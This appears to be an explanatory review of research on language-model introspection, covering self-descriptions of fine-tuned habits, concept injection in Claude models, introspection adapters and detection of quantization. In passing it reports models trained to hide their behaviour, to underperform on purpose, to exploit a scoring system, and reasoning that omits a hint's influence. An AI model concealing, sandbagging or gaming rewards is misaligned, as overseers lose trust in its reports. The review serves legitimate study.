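In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models to show a behaviour, using examples that didn't describe it. Some models learned to prefer gambles to guaranteed rewards, some to write insecure code, and some to play Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get a person to say a secret word without using the word or revealing its aim.

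The researchers then asked the models about themselves, with none of the examples in the context. A model that had learned to write insecure code could answer, "The code I write is insecure". Neither the fine-tuning data nor the prompt contained such a description. This result is the reverse of Saka's, in which a model trained on a sentence stating a rule could recite the rule but not follow it.

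In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the three experiments on open models with 9 to 32 billion weights. The models' self-descriptions matched their training in all answers about risk and 82% of answers about code. In the game, they matched 72% of the time when the secret word was "ring" and 68% when it was "spring".

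The questions made it easier for the models to describe their behaviour correctly. "Do you write secure or insecure code?" suggests only two answers, and one question about the game offered a list of ten words that included "ring". The paper's tables don't show how the models answered before fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell exactly how much of their accuracy came from the training.

In another experiment, Bozoukov and colleagues got similar rates, though somewhat lower ones in the game, by fine-tuning a single layer or by adding one fixed vector to the model's activations. When they used the risk vector on the questions about code, or the code vector on the questions about risk, the rate was only 10% to 22%. Leading questions alone therefore probably don't explain the high rates.

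The success of a single vector also suggests that fine-tuning may push the model towards the idea of risk in general, which makes it more likely both to take a gamble and to use the word "risk" about itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) similarly suggests that the pre-training text may already have linked unsafe code with statements about producing dangerous code. On this account, the training caused the self-description and the self-description is true, but the model didn't have to examine anything to produce it.

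### Reporting how much each consideration counts

A one-word description is easy to get right by association. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave models something much harder to guess. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each character cared about five features of the options, and the researchers drew the importance of each feature at random from −100 to 100. The character always chose the option with the higher total:

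total = sum over the five features of (importance × value)

As an example with invented numbers and only two features, suppose Macbeth assigns an importance of 80 to natural light and −40 to ceiling height. A condo that scores 0.9 for light and 0.5 for height gets 72 − 20 = 52, and one that scores 0.6 and 0.1 gets 48 − 4 = 44, so Macbeth chooses the first. The models saw 50 choices for each character but never the importance values.

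Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make 5,000 new choices and worked out from these how heavily each model weighed each feature. The results correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the weights the researchers had intended, so both models had learned the preferences well. The researchers also asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature. They did this in separate contexts, so the models couldn't see their earlier choices and infer the answer from them.

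| Stage of training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before learning the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The figures are correlations between the reported importance of each feature and its importance in the fine-tuned models' choices. In the first row, which is mainly a control, a model that had not learned the preferences could hardly guess them, so the fine-tuned models weren't relying on common sense about what people want in a condo.

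A correlation of 0.54 is still only moderate, since the reports account for about 29% of the variation in actual importance. Someone who relied on a single reported number could be badly misled. Further training on reports for half of the characters greatly improved the models' reports for the other half. The highest correlation found in people is about 0.80.

Training on reports also improved the models' descriptions of preferences they already had. For characters that had never appeared in fine-tuning, GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.40 to 0.70. Common sense may explain part of the starting correlations, because assumptions about what a character would want can shape both the choices and the reports.

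Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. When the models learned the preferences, they could also have learned to report them, just as a model that learns to gamble might learn to call itself a gambler.

### Whether a model knows itself better than an outsider does

One way to look for self-knowledge is to test whether a model has privileged access to a fact about itself, meaning that it can report the fact better than another model that has the same evidence. For example, a model might say that it is bad at multiplying three-digit numbers. If its training data contained many corrections of its multiplication, another model could reach the same conclusion from that data, so the statement wouldn't demonstrate privileged access.

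In an early test, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024, *Looking Inward*) asked models about the answers they would give, without letting them write those answers first. In a typical question, they quoted the beginning of a sentence from Wikipedia and asked for the second character of the model's continuation. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to predict its own answers and GPT-4o to predict Llama's, using the same number and mix of examples.

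On new kinds of prompts, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. The advantage in self-prediction therefore didn't depend on which model was more capable. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap, since its accuracy levelled off at about 35%.

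A second experiment tested whether a model's predictions about itself follow a change in its behaviour. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that could predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, which also changed GPT-4o's answers to other prompts. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although nobody had trained it to predict the new behaviour. So a model's self-reports can follow a change in its weights, but these reports were still wrong almost two thirds of the time.

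Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model might compute the beginning of its answer in its activations and then pick out the second character. This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long. They did no better than a simple guess at predicting the name of the main character in a story they would write, or the sentiment of a film review. Self-simulation would let a model predict its behaviour but not explain it.

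The advantage disappeared when the models predicted whether Llama would change an answer after being asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, reached 76.5%.

Song and colleagues object that Binder's pairs of models were too different. A model may predict its own behaviour better than GPT-4o can because GPT-4o is less similar to it, and a closely related model might do equally well. To control for similarity, they tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion weights, including versions that differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

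They used pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps" (an invented example). A model's underlying preference for the first sentence is:

preference = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

Song and colleagues compared the probabilities a model assigned to sentences with its answers when asked which sentence was better English. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a near-identical model, but they didn't. The correlations were also low, never above 0.25, even though the models were good at telling which sentences were grammatical. The researchers got the same result when they asked the models to choose the next word in news articles, encyclopedia text, nonsense sentences and random strings of words.

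The two studies are compatible. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour, and those models did poorly before this training. Song and colleagues tested models without such training and acknowledge that larger or commercial models might do better. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning their tendencies to respond in certain ways, and that ordinary training is enough to produce this access. It also found that the ability didn't transfer easily between tasks, which fits the uneven results in other studies.

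Privileged access may not be enough for introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out that a model judging the sentiment of a review also uses its own activations, yet nobody concludes that it is examining its representation of sentiment. They require evidence that the model represents its own states as such. By that standard, a model that simulates its answer or repeats stored self-knowledge isn't introspecting. Someone who only wants to know whether a chatbot has a certain habit can accept a weaker standard, that the report is accurate and caused by the habit.

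### A description that arrives later than the habit

Accuracy is easier to measure than causation. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (*Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, 2026) tried to measure both, using open models so that they could examine the weights. They repeated the experiment with fictional characters on Alibaba's Qwen3 models and tracked the models through training. They found that the 32-billion-parameter model learned a preference long before it could describe it.

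After 1,000 steps of training, the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers never trained the model on reports. At 1,000 steps, the model had already learned the new heuristics but would have described them inaccurately.

Smaller models learned to make the right choices but never learned to describe them well. The models with four and eight billion weights even tended to give reports that contradicted their choices, and the researchers can't explain why. A large Gemma model learned to give accurate reports without the delay. The 32-billion-weight Qwen model's reports also stayed fairly accurate throughout a single run in which it could reason in writing before answering.

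The researchers then looked for what had changed inside the model between the two stages. When they removed the fine-tuned changes layer by layer, the effects appeared five or six layers earlier in the model that gave accurate reports than in the model from the other stage. They proposed that the parts of the model that put things into words can use a preference only if an earlier layer has supplied it. They tested this on a model with 14 billion weights, which normally couldn't report its preferences. When they fine-tuned only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, its reports were much more accurate.

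They also built 32 pairs of models that made equally good choices, with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter in each pair. For each model, they estimated which of the fine-tuned weights mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting, then measured the overlap, where 1 means identical. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. To check that the overlap was real, they switched on only the weights that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer sets of weights to recover the same share of the effect.

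This is the best evidence so far that a model's description of a trained habit can come from the same source as the habit. It applies to simple preferences with five features, in models the researchers fine-tuned with small adapters. The two groups' scores also overlapped, so the measure can't establish whether a particular model's report is trustworthy. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that some models that report accurately but have low scores may be "correct confabulators", which give the right answer for an unrelated reason.

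### Asking without a hint

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of models to have odd habits, including 98 that followed a heuristic like always buying the cheapest home. They then used questions such as whether the model had any unusual characteristics that appeared only with certain prompts. A chatbot that volunteers that it has developed a new heuristic does so without being given two answers to choose from, and these questions are closer to that situation than a two-choice test is.

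Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights named their habit less than 10% of the time, and the larger ones did no better. Bozoukov and colleagues found much higher rates. The models and habits were different, but the questions probably explain much of the gap. A model only has to favour one of two answers to choose "insecure" over "secure", while an open question requires it to identify one habit among everything it does.

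Shenoy and colleagues then trained an introspection adapter, a set of added weights that makes a model describe its habits. They trained a single adapter on many models, each paired with a correct description of its habit, and tested it on models not used in training. The share of correct descriptions rose to 37.7% for the smallest Qwen3 model and 77.3% for the largest.

The adapter also worked on models that other researchers had trained to hide their behaviour. It produced at least one correct description for 50 of 56 such models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. This suggests that information about a habit is often in the weights even when the model doesn't report it.

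The adapter also produces false descriptions. It reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of its answers about two models that underperformed on purpose, but also in 15.8% of its answers about other models that didn't. It was worse at describing habits that were already in the model when the researchers trained the adapter. It described two such habits at rates of 8% and 10%, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers added the habits afterwards. An ordinary user has no adapter to attach to a commercial chatbot, so the rate of under 10% without one is more relevant to an unprompted claim, though the test didn't include commercial models.

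### A true habit and an invented procedure

Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, as taught in school, but Anthropic found that it had used two parallel paths. The school method also gives the right answer, so nothing in the reply would make a user doubt the explanation.

Written reasoning can mislead in a similar way. When researchers gave reasoning models questions that contained a hint, the models often changed their answers because of the hint without mentioning it. Plunkett and colleagues note that such studies test whether models spontaneously report what influenced them, whereas their own experiment tested whether models can report it when asked. A model that doesn't mention an influence spontaneously might still be able to report it when asked. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) conclude in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*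 that a model's account of how it wrote a creative text is not a valid example of introspection.

These failures are compatible with the successes because a habit has broader effects than a procedure. A preference for risk affects many answers, and one change in the activations can influence both a model's choices and its description of itself. The two paths for adding 36 and 59 are active only briefly, in layers the model has never learned to describe. Geiping (2026) points out in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* that language models don't observe their internal states during ordinary training, and so can't accurately report them. But they have seen many explanations of how to carry the one, so when asked how they added two numbers, they are very likely to describe the school method, whatever method they used.

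The introspection adapters had the same limits, although Shenoy and colleagues trained them specifically to describe behaviour. They tested one adapter on nine models that complied with encoded harmful requests but refused the same requests in plain English. The adapter correctly described the compliance at least once for seven of the models, but it never mentioned the encoding. It identified 16 of 52 habits in a model trained to exploit flaws in a scoring system, compared with 2 that the model described without the adapter. It never stated that all the habits were aimed at pleasing the scoring system.

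So a chatbot could be right that it tends to give cautious advice but wrong about why it gave a particular piece of advice. The importance values in the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues are more detailed than a broad tendency but, unlike the reason for a single piece of advice, stay the same over many choices. The models reported these values with moderate accuracy.

### Habits picked up in a conversation

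The experiments above trained new habits into a model's weights. They don't test habits that a chatbot picks up in a conversation, which is what most users have in mind when a chatbot says it has learned. They also mostly test whether a model can describe its current behaviour. A claim that a habit is new requires a comparison with earlier behaviour, and Bozoukov and colleagues supplied that information by telling a model that they had fine-tuned it.

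A chatbot has an easier way to report its behaviour accurately during a conversation, because the evidence is in its context. If a user has asked five times for shorter answers, the chatbot can use those requests to report that it now writes shorter answers. Plunkett and colleagues kept choices and reports in separate contexts to rule this out.

Whether such a report would count as introspection depends partly on how introspection is defined. Comșa and Shanahan describe a model that correctly inferred its own temperature setting, and they accept this as a minimal example of introspection. According to Atkinson and colleagues, Song and others objected that a causal link between the setting and the report isn't enough without privileged access.

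To adapt the outsider test to a chat, a user could remove the chatbot's claims about itself from the conversation, paste the rest into a different chatbot, and ask what habits the first one seems to have picked up. If the second chatbot gives the same description, the first didn't need special knowledge of itself to give it. If only the first describes a habit, and the habit then shows up in its later answers, that might suggest such knowledge. The user would still have to check that the first chatbot wasn't using saved notes or hidden instructions that the second couldn't see, and that it didn't adopt the habit because it had said it would.

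## Tests of whether models can detect their own internal states

A model that correctly describes a trained-in habit may have learned the description along with the habit. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) avoided this problem by inserting a state into a model's activations and asking the model whether it noticed anything. The model couldn't have learned in training which state would be inserted in a particular chat, so a correct answer had to depend on its internal state at the time.

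### Two standards for introspection

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspection only if it meets four criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | The description is true | A model claims to know something that it doesn't know |
| Grounding | The description would change if the state changed | A model calls itself a transformer because its training taught it to, without inspecting its own design |
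| Internality | The state affects the description through the activations and not through text the model has written | A model works out that a user has tricked it into breaking its rules by reading its own strange replies |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers that it is in the state before it describes the state | Someone stimulates neurons that favour the word "love", and the model completes "I am thinking about" with "love" |

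The last criterion is the hardest to test. Lindsey approached it by asking the model whether it noticed an unexpected thought, since a mere tendency to write "love" doesn't make it answer "yes". Lindsey acknowledges that this evidence is only indirect.

Comșa and Shanahan have a looser standard. They require the report to be accurate and causally connected to the state, but they allow that connection to run through the model's own text. In their example, they asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high".

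The temperature influenced the sentence, which influenced the answer, so both reports meet the looser standard. They fail Lindsey's internality criterion because anyone could have reached the same conclusion by reading the sentence. Without the writing exercise, Gemini usually replied that it had no temperature setting.

Lindsey's stricter standard is useful for finding out whether a model has information about itself that its text doesn't reveal.

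### How concept injection works

Lindsey's method, concept injection, has four steps:

1. Record the model's activations at one layer just before it answers "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activations for the same request with other words. The difference is a vector that represents bread.
2. In a new chat, explain to the model that researchers may inject a thought into its activations, and ask whether it detects one.
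3. While the model processes the question and answers it, add the vector to its activations at the same layer.
4. Repeat the question without adding anything, to count false alarms.

The third step is a simple sum:

new activations = ordinary activations + strength × concept vector

The word "bread" appears nowhere in the chat. To succeed, the model must give a coherent answer that reports detecting a thought and identifies the concept. The report must come before any mention of the concept, because otherwise the model could write the word, notice that it was out of place, and infer that someone had planted it. This happened in one trial, where the model started to deny detecting anything, wrote that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", and then changed its answer.

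### How often Claude noticed

Lindsey tested nine released Claude models on 50 randomly chosen words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, then the most capable, did best. At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. None of the released models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection, so their true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%.

Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts best when they were injected about two thirds of the way through the model's layers. Weak injections usually went undetected, and strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. At higher strengths, the concept dominated the answer. After a strong injection of "dust", for example, the model described a faint speck of dust as though it could see one. Stronger injections often produced garbled text. Sometimes the model denied detecting anything even though the concept plainly affected its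 words, as in "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

The wording of the question mattered too. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment, it said yes in 42% of trials with an injected concept and 20% of trials without one. By the odds formula used earlier for chatbots' claims to have learned, a "yes" only about doubles the odds that a concept was injected. Only 2 of the 50 answers with an injection suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

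Even in successful trials, Lindsey could verify only that the model had detected a thought and identified its subject. Opus 4.1 often added that the thought felt intense or unnatural, and it may have made those details up.

Models can also change their activations when asked. Lindsey told Opus 4.1 to copy out a sentence while thinking about aquariums. Its activations resembled the vector representing aquariums more than when it was told not to think about them. The resemblance disappeared by the last layer, so it had effectively no influence on the text. The model modified its own state in a weak sense, but a user's instruction started the change and the weights stayed the same.

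### A thought or just a disturbance

Injecting a concept might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. Other models may be more affected. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that injection shifts answers towards "yes", and that models are much better at detecting an intervention than at identifying it.

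*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which injection was stronger, so a tendency to answer "yes" wouldn't help. The model could identify the stronger injection when the concept was injected in the first few layers but not in late ones, and it did better when the strengths were further apart.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) also repeated Lindsey's experiment on open models and found that the results depended heavily on the prompt, though some evidence of introspection remained after controls. The researchers had originally interpreted one control differently, but later decided that their analysis had been incomplete. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that models can detect an anomaly but often make up the concept behind it.

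Researchers disagree about whether a model that detects an anomaly in its internal state is introspecting. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* that Singh and colleagues argue the results are consistent with general anomaly detection. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be introspection, provided the model's report is grounded and internal and doesn't simply translate the disturbance into words. The dispute is partly about how to define introspection. Models often identify the wrong concept, and that finding matters more to someone deciding whether to believe a chatbot's account of how it has changed.

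### Thoughts planted earlier in the conversation

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (*Latent Introspection*, 2026) tested whether a model could detect an injection after it had ended. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. While the model processed a fixed first exchange, they injected one of nine concepts, then stopped the injection. Its effects remained in the activations that the program stores during a chat. They then asked the model whether there had been an injection and measured the probability that it would answer "yes".

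With no background information, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states and summarising Lindsey's results, these probabilities rose to 0.8% and 39.9%. The model already had the ability to detect injections, but its answers without the document barely showed it. When the researchers read out the intermediate layers as if each were the last, the probability of "yes" was close to 100% near layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

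The model could also identify some of the concepts from a list. With the most favourable prompt, it gave the correct answer a probability of 99.9% for programming and 89% for death, but it never identified cats or bread. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect on its answers.

In a control test, injection barely affected answers to plain factual questions, but it raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. With some prompts, answers to these questions shifted more than answers to the question about injection. Some of the effect on the injection question may therefore come from uncertainty rather than detection.

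The helpful document also didn't improve accuracy for every model. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 75.2% without it to 37.9% with it, which is worse than guessing. A negative result with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability, and a positive result may not carry over to another model.

### The parts that produce the report

Zou and colleagues devised a test in which a general preference for answering "yes" can't raise a model's score. They gave a model ten labelled words and either injected a concept at one of them or injected nothing. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't get clues from its own writing.

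| Model | Correct label after an injection | Correct "none" without an injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Guessing among the ten words would be correct 10% of the time. However, the researchers selected the concepts that each model located best, so these rates are higher than they would be for randomly chosen concepts. The results behind the averages also varied widely. With digits in shuffled order as labels, Llama reported an injection in about 87% of the trials that had none.

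The researchers then used activation patching to find the attention heads responsible. In each model, they selected 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers, which influence whether the model reports a change. One or two "router heads" in a later layer help determine which word it names. When the gate heads' outputs came from an injection at one word and the router heads' outputs came from an injection at another, the model usually named the router heads' word. When the researchers restored the gate heads' normal outputs, the model mostly stopped naming words, even if the router heads' outputs still carried the injection's location.

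This is good evidence that the disturbance caused the reports. It also shows that a model can have information about its state and still answer "none", as Qwen2.5-Coder did when its last layers suppressed the "yes".

### Ratings on a scale

Some evaluations ask a model to rate its own state and treat the number as a measurement. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested this practice on eight open models with 1 to 27 billion weights. They held 100 ten-turn conversations with each model and, after every reply, asked it to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was.

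Researchers compared the ratings with probes, which are directions in the activations that distinguish, for example, replies written in a happy role from replies written in a sad one. A probe measures how closely the activations resemble those of the role, so a high score doesn't establish that the model feels anything.

The ratings depended on the activations. When Martorell and Bianchi steered a model by adding a probe's direction to its activations, the matching rating moved as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. But in ordinary conversation, the ratings were only weakly related to the model's state before the question. Where a rating and its probe were clearly related, the probe explained 13.6% of the variation in ratings when measured after the question, but only 2.0% when measured before it.

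Asking the question changed what the researchers were trying to measure. Compared with the user's real next message, the question moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the last reply moved the score just as much.

A rating could also follow the wrong state. Only 9 of the 32 ratings were most strongly linked to the probe for the state being rated. In Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, the happiness rating followed the interest probe far more closely than the happiness probe. Larger models were no better at this.

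The ratings were especially misleading about change. Over ten turns, the models' ratings of their happiness, interest and focus rose on average, while the probe scores for all three fell. A chatbot that says it has become happier during a conversation may therefore be wrong even about the direction of the change.

### Training a model to sense its own state

In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping trained models to report ordinary facts about their own computation that a program can check. This avoids relying on injected concepts, which are unnatural, or happiness, which is hard to define. Some models divide their layers into many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Geiping asked questions such as which expert the router in layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat". In a model with 256 experts per layer, a random guess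 has a 1 in 256 chance of being right.

Training changes a model's routing, so the correct answers to questions about that routing may change too. Geiping therefore recomputed the correct answers at every training step. The models learned to answer many of the questions, including some about next-token probabilities. They failed on others, such as how much of the routing weight went to the top expert. When two experts were almost tied, the model could name one of the two but did no better than chance at identifying which it had used.

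Geiping also looked at cases where training had changed the correct answer. The trained models mostly gave the new answer. This shows that they were reporting their present state rather than memorised facts about the original model. But a model can report its present state correctly without being able to detect that this state has changed.

### Asking a model whether its weights have changed

Concept injection doesn't change a model's weights, so none of the successes above shows that a model can detect such a change. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) tested this more directly in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, named after a neurological condition in which patients don't recognise their own impairments. They quantized four open models, rounding each weight from 16 bits to 8 or 4 to save space.

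Izawa and colleagues asked original and quantized models whether they had an anomaly, whether they were quantized, and how many bits their weights used. The 8-bit models answered much as the originals did. Some 4-bit models reported quantization more often, but others didn't, and the results varied greatly with the rounding method. The researchers attribute the differences to a general loss of ability rather than to self-knowledge. Giving the models samples of their own writing didn't help consistently.

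The activations still contained the information. A simple classifier that read them right after the first rounded layer could distinguish the 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions with nearly 100% accuracy. A similar classifier that read the generated text was right just under 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

Izawa and colleagues then trained one LoRA adapter on all three versions. With the adapter attached, the models always reported their number of bits correctly. But when they applied the adapter to 8-bit models made with other rounding methods, every model answered that it had 16-bit weights. The adapter had learned to recognise the traces of one method and couldn't detect rounding in general.

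Rounding nearly every weight is very different from teaching a model a new habit, so these failures don't prove that a model could never detect fine-tuning. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accidentally came closer to testing this. In one version of their experiment, they falsely told Qwen2.5-Coder that they had fine-tuned its weights towards a concept, and asked about that instead of an injection. With the helpful document, its answers distinguished chats with an injection from chats without one 84% of the time, compared with 70% when the prompt described the injection correctly. The model had detected a real disturbance, but whenever it answered "yes", it was wrongly confirming a change to its weights.

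The wording of a test question can also tell a model about its training history. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) asked fine-tuned models to summarise the news stories in their "most recent training update", which revealed to the models that they had been updated.

A model with the right tools can examine its weights directly. Fan and colleagues tested a model that found a damaged matrix in a copy of itself by running code on the weights, as any engineer with the file could have done.

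### Present states and past ones

A chatbot can't compare its present behaviour with its earlier behaviour unless the context contains examples of the latter. Its activations depend only on its present weights and the present text, so after a developer changes the weights, the model has no old activations to compare with the new ones.

Models can misjudge even their most recent actions. Lindsey forced Opus 4.1 to give an irrelevant one-word answer, "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. But when Lindsey injected a vector for "bread" into its activations before the forced answer, the model accepted the word as intentional and invented a reason for it. So the model monitors itself to some extent, using its earlier activations to judge what it intended. Altering those activations can therefore make it give a false account of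 its intentions.

*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) tested whether models notice when the reasoning they wrote before answering has been altered. The models detected the changes only slightly better than chance, and only when warned that there might be some. They were no better at detecting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's.

Izawa and colleagues suggest having a model memorise its activation pattern before any change, as a reference point for reporting later deviations. To test this on a new habit, researchers could fine-tune the habit into one copy of the model, leave another copy unchanged, and ask both the same neutral question to see whether the fine-tuned copy more often claims to have changed.
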